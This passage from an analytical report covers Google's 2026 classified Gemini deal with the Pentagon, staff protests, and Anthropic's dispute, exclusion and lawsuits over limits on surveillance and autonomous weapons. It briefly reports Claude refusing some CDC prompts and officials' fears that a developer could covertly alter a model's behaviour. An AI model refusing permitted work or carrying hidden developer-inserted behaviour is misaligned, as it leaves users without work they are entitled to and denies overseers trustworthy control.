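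Turner objects that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. A company that promises only to decide when the time comes cannot violate that promise. Google had a fair point that a list written in 2018 might not suit general-purpose models well, but it could have rewritten the two prohibitions instead of dropping them.

The revision came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025). The timing may reflect a wish to please the new administration, but it fits a wish to catch up with competitors equally well. In either case, Google acted eleven months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" language in a memo.

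### The classified agreement

Gemini, Google's family of AI models, was in wide military use before the classified deal. It powered GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with 80,000 users and had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). Use on classified networks is more consequential because the military uses them for mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

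On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to open Gemini to those networks. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who confirmed the agreement and a Google spokesperson who said the company had amended its existing contract. The spokesperson said the deal included API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the model.

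The detailed terms come from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned that The Information's account of the central clause came from a single unnamed person and that Google had not confirmed the wording. A separate source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios, which reported it in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

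According to The Information, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Under the reported terms, Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own.

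| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles | Reported 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose main purpose is to injure people | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Pentagon "should not" use the AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Pentagon "should not" use the AI for domestic mass surveillance; the oversight proviso may apply here too |
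| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The government, within the law |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the "should not" wording carries no legal weight. The Pentagon would know that Google disliked a use but could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center at New York University said that "appropriate human oversight" of weapons need not mean that a person stands between identifying a target and the order to fire.

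The surveillance wording is also weak because existing law, according to experts who spoke to Nolan, lets agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to assemble it into profiles of Americans. A lawful use can therefore be what most people would call mass surveillance. If Gemini's filters blocked such a task, Google would, on Bullock's reading, have to lift the block.

### The letter and Google's answer

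On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They came from DeepMind, the cloud division and elsewhere, and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They also wanted Google to disclose its military contracts and set up a standing ethics board that includes employees (Quartz, 2026).

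Their main argument was that Google could not see what people asked Gemini to do on classified networks, because those networks have no connection to the public internet. They wrote that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted by The Next Web. If they were right, even a binding prohibition would have been hard to enforce without some way to audit the Pentagon's use.

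In March, Turner drafted 25 pages of contract terms that would have prohibited untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body inside Google would have advised on contracts, and the company would have had to report to its AI staff whenever it overrode that advice. Turner says Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, referred the draft to two senior policy officials, who never gave him an assessment. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

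Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the deal to staff the next day. He told them the company had "proudly" worked with defence departments and would continue to do so, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) quotes him as writing that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". A spokesperson said Google still supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

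### The drone contest Google left

Only two months earlier, Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. The Pentagon wanted a system that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the drones, according to SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*. Google's proposal had advanced in the contest before the company told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing.

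Google officially attributed its withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest to a lack of "resourcing". Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Both explanations could be true. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reported that a Google spokesperson said the company preferred to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective".

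If the ethics review did decide the matter, Google still refused in 2026 to build custom weapons but would supply general-purpose tools. Google had listed that distinction among its considerations in 2018 and kept it in the 2025 revision. It is a weak safeguard on a classified network, where the Pentagon could put a general-purpose model to some of the uses that Google had declined to build for. But it did lead Google to give up a chance to earn a lot of money.

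This refusal was also much easier than the one the staff wanted. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI had also advanced in the contest, so the Pentagon did not need Google. Google withdrew without publicity and did not challenge the Pentagon's right to build the drones. Within eleven weeks, Google and the Pentagon had signed the classified agreement.

### Why the staff won once and lost once

One explanation is that employees lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers. She also said that Google learned from the 2018 revolt and closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. The 2026 letter had about a thousand signatures a week after the deal, a quarter of the 2018 total, and about a third of the first 580 signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.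 One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never announced it to them.

The labour market explains less about the leading AI researchers, who remain hard to replace. Turner assumed that Google would accept losing 100 ordinary research engineers but might change course if a few top researchers threatened to leave. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in a court brief, but Turner can only guess, from the weakness of Google's contract, that Dean never threatened to resign over it.

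Dean left in August, more than three months after the signing, and no public evidence connects his departure to the deal. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports his departure as part of wider trouble at DeepMind. Google may therefore never have faced the kind of pressure most likely to change its position.

Known resignations over the deal were also few and scattered. By July, Turner knew of one other, by a director in Android security whose protest was covered in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the engineer Sofia Liguori left in October over Google's military work for the United States and Israel. The researcher Andreas Kirsch also left that month, saying that Google seemed to know little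 about how the Pentagon used its technology and seemed unable to veto those uses, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report.

Staff pressure did affect the Pentagon. In March 2026 the New York Times, in a report that Turner quotes, said Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The brief that Dean and other Google researchers signed for Anthropic added to the officials' worry that the company might "bow out again". Their reluctance may have slowed the deal. It may also have given Google a reason to accept looser terms than a supplier with no history of refusal would have accepted, though nobody involved has said so.

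The presence of competitors is a stronger explanation than the labour market, although Google was also replaceable in 2018, as Palantir soon showed. By 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted classified work on similar terms, so Google could not hope that refusing would lead to better ones. It was in the position of a lab in the prisoner's dilemma whose rival has already dropped the limit. Google's spokesperson presented the deal as membership of "a broad consortium" of AI suppliers. But competition doesn't explain why Google reportedly gave up control of its safety settings when OpenAI said it had kept control of its own.

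The size of the defence market is a weaker explanation for Google's decisions than it appears. Maven was worth about $9 million to Google, while the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone. But Google gave up a chance at a $10 billion contract in 2018, and the contract amended in 2026 is worth at most $200 million, less than 0.1% of the $240 billion in outstanding orders that Google's cloud business reported that spring. If Google did act for money, it was probably to win later contracts or to avoid losing existing ones.

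A changed view of China explains the 2025 revision better than the 2026 contract. GZERO Media had already suggested in October 2018 that Google's withdrawals from Pentagon work could give China an edge, but Google withdrew anyway. By 2025 its executives were making a similar argument about democracies and their rivals. But believing that democracies must lead in AI is no reason to accept every term a democratic government proposes. As Turner argues, Google could have supplied the uses it approved of and refused the others. Its exit from the drone contest suggests that its managers also didn't think the rivalry justified all military work.

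That leaves the example the Pentagon made of Anthropic, which it had shut out two months earlier for refusing the same language. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the threat to Anthropic stood, the government could use it against Google in any later negotiation. Google had more at risk from such a threat than Anthropic did, including its other government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. It had also agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, so it had good reason to follow what happened to the company.

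Anthropic's punishment cannot have set Google on course for a classified deal, though it probably made backing out late look much more dangerous. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic was excluded, Turner cited press reports that Google was already "close" to a classified deal for all lawful uses and had accepted that standard for unclassified work.

The decisive change seems to have come earlier, when Google's management decided it wanted this business and removed the rules that prevented it. The staff in 2018 were asking a company without a settled policy to give up one small contract, whereas in 2026 they were asking it to reverse a policy it had already adopted, at a time when its rivals were signing and the one lab that refused was being punished. The staff were also less well organised in 2026, which made that harder, but a petition as large as the one in 2018 might well have failed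 too.

Accepting the Pentagon's terms did not secure Google's position as a supplier. On 31 August the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the portal that Gemini had helped build up (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). When Google signed in April, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said he wanted to avoid depending on any single vendor.

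## Anthropic and the Pentagon: how a contract dispute became an exclusion

Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together for about two years under restrictions that neither side treated as a problem. They then fell out over two of those restrictions, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a danger to national security. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit made public the negotiators' emails and the government's internal justification, so the escalation can be followed almost day by day.

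Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains most of the chronology. She noted which facts the government did not dispute, so her account of events is more reliable than either party's, though her view of the government's motives is more contestable. She ruled on 27 August that the exclusion was unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation four weeks later (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

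### Two years under the restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person confirming each one.

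With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement gave Anthropic a prestigious customer and the Pentagon a model that its officials described as "far and away the best", according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The restrictions had little effect on the Pentagon as long as it had no plans for the two prohibited uses.

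Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivery. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) doubted the company's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude, and Judge Lin's findings support that doubt.

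### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI portal. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", a change of position that Anthropic dates to September. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

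To get a single standard for all its suppliers, the Pentagon risked losing the only frontier model on its classified networks. Anthropic could reach far more military users through the portal, but accepting the clause meant giving up any say over the two uses that worried it most, when some of its engineers were already uneasy about military work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

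From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Judge Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful. Hegseth's memo of 9 January probably left Michael less room to compromise. An exception for Anthropic, which before the memo would have affected one supplier, would now have contradicted an order covering every AI contract in the department, and other suppliers could have asked for the same treatment.

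Michael told Amodei that the proposed guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to emails described by The Next Web (2026). Amodei kept to his two limits.

The dispute was also becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, including by democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. The press quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not employ models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Each side now had more to lose by conceding. Anthropic would have abandoned a principle its chief executive had just defended in print, and Hegseth would have publicly given way to a contractor.

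In mid-February a senior official told Axios that the Pentagon might end its relationship with Anthropic entirely. The official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. At that point Anthropic could still expect its refusal to create problems for the Pentagon.

### Why the Pentagon wanted no exceptions

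The Pentagon's main argument was about who commands the military. In a statement, it refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by forbidding lawful uses of an important tool (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

Officials also thought the two restrictions would be hard to apply. The official who spoke to Axios saw a considerable grey area around both, and argued that it would be unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual cases with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block a task. Michael rejected one line that Amodei tried to draw, replying that the military did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons.

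Anthropic may have strengthened this objection by trying to be flexible. In a sworn declaration, Michael recalled a meeting on 4 December at which the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He took this to mean Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic denies ever asking for one, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage policy. A commander could still reasonably object to a rule whose exceptions depend on reaching an executive by phone.

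In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael also wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.

Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a Claude model doesn't change after delivery and that Anthropic has no access to it. To alter the model's behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test before anyone used it in operations.

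The government then fell back on a narrower worry, that Anthropic could secretly build its own "moral and policy judgments" into a future model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, since developers influence what a model will refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, though Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem and Judge Lin saw no sign of malice. Testing can also miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. But this applies to any developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust.

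A question about a military raid had added to that distrust. The military used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official who spoke to Axios, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical matters.

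Michael later cited what appears to be the same incident as a reason for distrusting Anthropic. He did not identify any attempt by the company to stop the use in question, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to it. Even so, officials may have wondered whether a supplier that asked questions about one operation would support later ones.

Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic on the eve of the war with Iran, when military planners had good reason to want certainty about their tools. In the first strikes, US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). Anthropic had not lifted its two restrictions, so they evidently allowed a great deal of war-fighting. Amodei had also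 told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

The Pentagon's best argument was therefore about future operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from buying from Anthropic.

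### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because it considered its own model unreliable. Large language models can make mistakes or act against the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk rises when humans supervise them less. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, where an error might kill American troops or civilians. He said that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. By this reasoning, Anthropic should be willing to lift the restriction if its models become reliable enough.

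Anthropic's other objection, about surveillance of Americans, would become stronger as models improve. It argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies may lawfully compile profiles of Americans from purchased data. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei pointed out to Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would allow what Anthropic wanted to forbid. He thought the Pentagon's draft contract language would in effect remove both red lines, according to The Next Web.

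Anthropic was setting terms only for its own product, though Congress may be the better judge of whether surveillance law is out of date. The company accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. It told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But it changed a separate safety policy in the same month, so not all of its stated commitments were equally fixed.

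### Two threats and a refusal

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. Judge Lin relied on an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon.

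He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

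If Anthropic gave in, it would keep its government business but show future customers that threats could move its red lines. If it refused, it could lose much of its market or control over its own product. Hegseth's options had drawbacks too. If he only ended the contract, other suppliers would learn that they would lose one contract at most by refusing. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would keep the model available but risk a long court case. Excluding the company would deter other suppliers but deprive the military of its best-established model just before a war.

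On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that he could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he added that some uses could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could do safely.

By publishing this, Amodei showed staff and customers that the company had kept its word, made it harder to back down later, and gave officials a new grievance. On 2 March, Michael explained how Anthropic had grown from a manageable negotiating problem into an "unacceptable" threat. He listed its insistence on restrictions, the supposed approval role, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its question about a military operation, most of which concerned how Anthropic had negotiated.

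### From social media posts to a formal designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

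Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March in letters dated 3 March and based on two procurement laws. The three measures differed considerably in scope.

| Measure | Who had to act | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military |
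| Formal designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and companies working on its contracts | Buying Anthropic's products or using them in that work |

Hegseth's post was the most dangerous of these for Anthropic, because many large companies that buy AI also sell something to the military. For several days, customers had only the posts to go by. The formal designation, when it came, was narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that their company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to O'Brien and Toropin.

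The six-month phase-out gave Hegseth part of what he had sought with each of his threats. The military still had Claude when the war began, and other suppliers saw what had happened to a company that refused. Anthropic formally kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon, the customer they applied to.

The government announced the punishment before it completed the paperwork. Michael wrote his memo three days after the two posts, and Judge Lin found that the memo contained the government's entire rationale. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The order of events is consistent with her conclusion but doesn't show what Hegseth privately believed.

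### Calling a company a danger while asking for its help

One of the two laws defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying the military. After calling the company a risk, he required it to provide its services for up to six more months.

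Michael also kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." He hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". Anthropic received notice of the designation later that day.

In April the government took an interest in Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed collaborating on it, in talks that Anthropic called productive. Judge Lin cites press reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing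 rules for other agencies to use it.

Judge Lin's explanation is that Michael was trying to agree a contract while Trump and Hegseth were punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising them. She thought it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal after the punishment.

A more charitable explanation is that the Pentagon needed Anthropic's models but distrusted the company. Either of Hegseth's threats would have ended the Pentagon's reliance on a supplier that set conditions, by removing the conditions or the supplier. Michael may have thought that a signed contract would make Anthropic acceptable again. Mythos was also a different case, because neither disputed restriction matters much when an agency uses a model to secure its own software.

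But the government undermined this explanation in court by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If officials believed that in February, accepting their terms would not have removed the risk, so it is unclear why they offered Anthropic the chance. The designation makes more sense as a negotiating penalty, which would have no purpose once Anthropic agreed. On this reading, officials had to cite a sabotage risk because the statute required one.

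### What the exclusion cost

The direct loss was small. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon had cancelled the agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's $14 billion in annualised revenue in February.

But Anthropic depends on the government for more than the contract. A firm's dependence on a customer is the share of its revenue that the customer can take away, directly or by influencing other buyers. Civilian agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's post. Within a week the Treasury had removed it, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it, and the State Department had told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

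Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers, expecting "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier. Some defence technology firms switched to other models, while many of Anthropic's investors stayed silent, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026). One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which does not involve weapons. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it.

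Anthropic estimated that, if the government could enforce all the measures, the company would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be about a seventh of its annualised revenue in February, and 20 times the most it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement in a year.

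Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for help, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger. The full effect never became visible because Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. An appeals court panel considered the harm less serious and refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. It described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges gave more weight to leaving the Pentagon in charge of how it obtained AI during an active conflict.

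The dispute also brought Anthropic new customers. The company said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, so the government evidently could not turn every buyer against it. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's own business, but its refusal was much riskier if the government could also drive away contractors. In late February, nobody knew whether courts would allow that.

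The exclusion also affected other contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and a "compliance crisis", with no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. They feared that the government could treat them the same way without any prior findings. That fear may be useful to the Pentagon if it makes suppliers more compliant, but it also gives companies a reason to be wary of military work.

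### Replacing Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed that the military had already used Claude in the attack on Iran, hours after Trump's ban, and was still using it.

Parts of the department moved away from Anthropic at different speeds. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, a Marine Corps colonel said that his service would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, the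 Palantir software that continues the project Google left in 2018. In July the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an American report.

On 10 September Michael announced that about 90% of the transition was complete. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that this figure referred to classified work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

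Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had negotiated with Anthropic, so he had an interest in presenting the change as an improvement, and he gave no test results. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. That reliance had been Anthropic's main source of leverage in February, and the Pentagon needed more than six months to end it. Hegseth's claim that the Pentagon had many other vendors was therefore premature, at least for classified work, but it was largely true by the autumn.

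Accounts conflict on when the military finished replacing Claude. In October a Pentagon official confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 summarised that report in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026). But several of the BBC's sources said Claude had remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official added that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful.

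If those sources are right, the Pentagon missed both its 180-day deadline and Michael's end-of-September target. Their account doesn't necessarily contradict his statement about Maven, since the last 10% of the work may have run on other systems. It is unclear whether the Pentagon official's confirmation covered Mythos, which the NSA had reportedly begun deploying in April.

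## What the courts decided in the Anthropic cases

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, two courts considered whether it could also label Anthropic a danger to national security. They reached opposite results under the two laws Hegseth had invoked. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy AI from another company.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 because no single court could hear all its claims. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a supplier has 60 days to challenge its exclusion and must do so directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. An appeals court generally cannot take other federal claims that no trial court has heard, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore took its complaints about Trump's ban, Hegseth's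 post and the designation under an older law to a trial court in California.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Lawfare. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 Act, at 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers more people and more kinds of conduct.

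| | § 3252 (2011) | § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
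| The feared result | Someone spies on, blocks, disrupts or "otherwise degrade[s]" the system | Someone spies on, blocks, disrupts or "otherwise manipulate[s]" the product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |

Under either law, the Secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The important difference is between "subvert" and "manipulate". A supplier that subverts a system works against its customer, usually in secret, but a supplier could arguably manipulate a product openly.

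### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. Chambers quotes her as calling Trump's order "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process". Her injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

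Lin issued her final judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial because she found no material facts in dispute. She first held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without those statements.

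The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute reached the press. Michael had also complained in his memo about the company's conduct in the press.

Courts usually give the government more latitude over its contractors' speech than over the general public's, because it has services to run. Lin held that this latitude did not apply because officials had gone well beyond what a dissatisfied customer does, barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling other companies to shun it. She added that they would have lost under the more lenient test too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether the government could lawfully cancel a contract solely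 to stop criticism of the President.

Lin's second ground was due process. She held that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the § 3252 designation only after it sued.

Earlier notice might have changed the government's assessment, because Anthropic could have corrected a technical mistake in it. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

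The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and it asked Lin to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote. She refused, partly because the Pentagon could have enforced the order quietly by withholding future contracts from companies that ignored it.

Lin read § 3252, the law used for the formal designation, as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the law's safeguards. Hegseth had sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any milder measure. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

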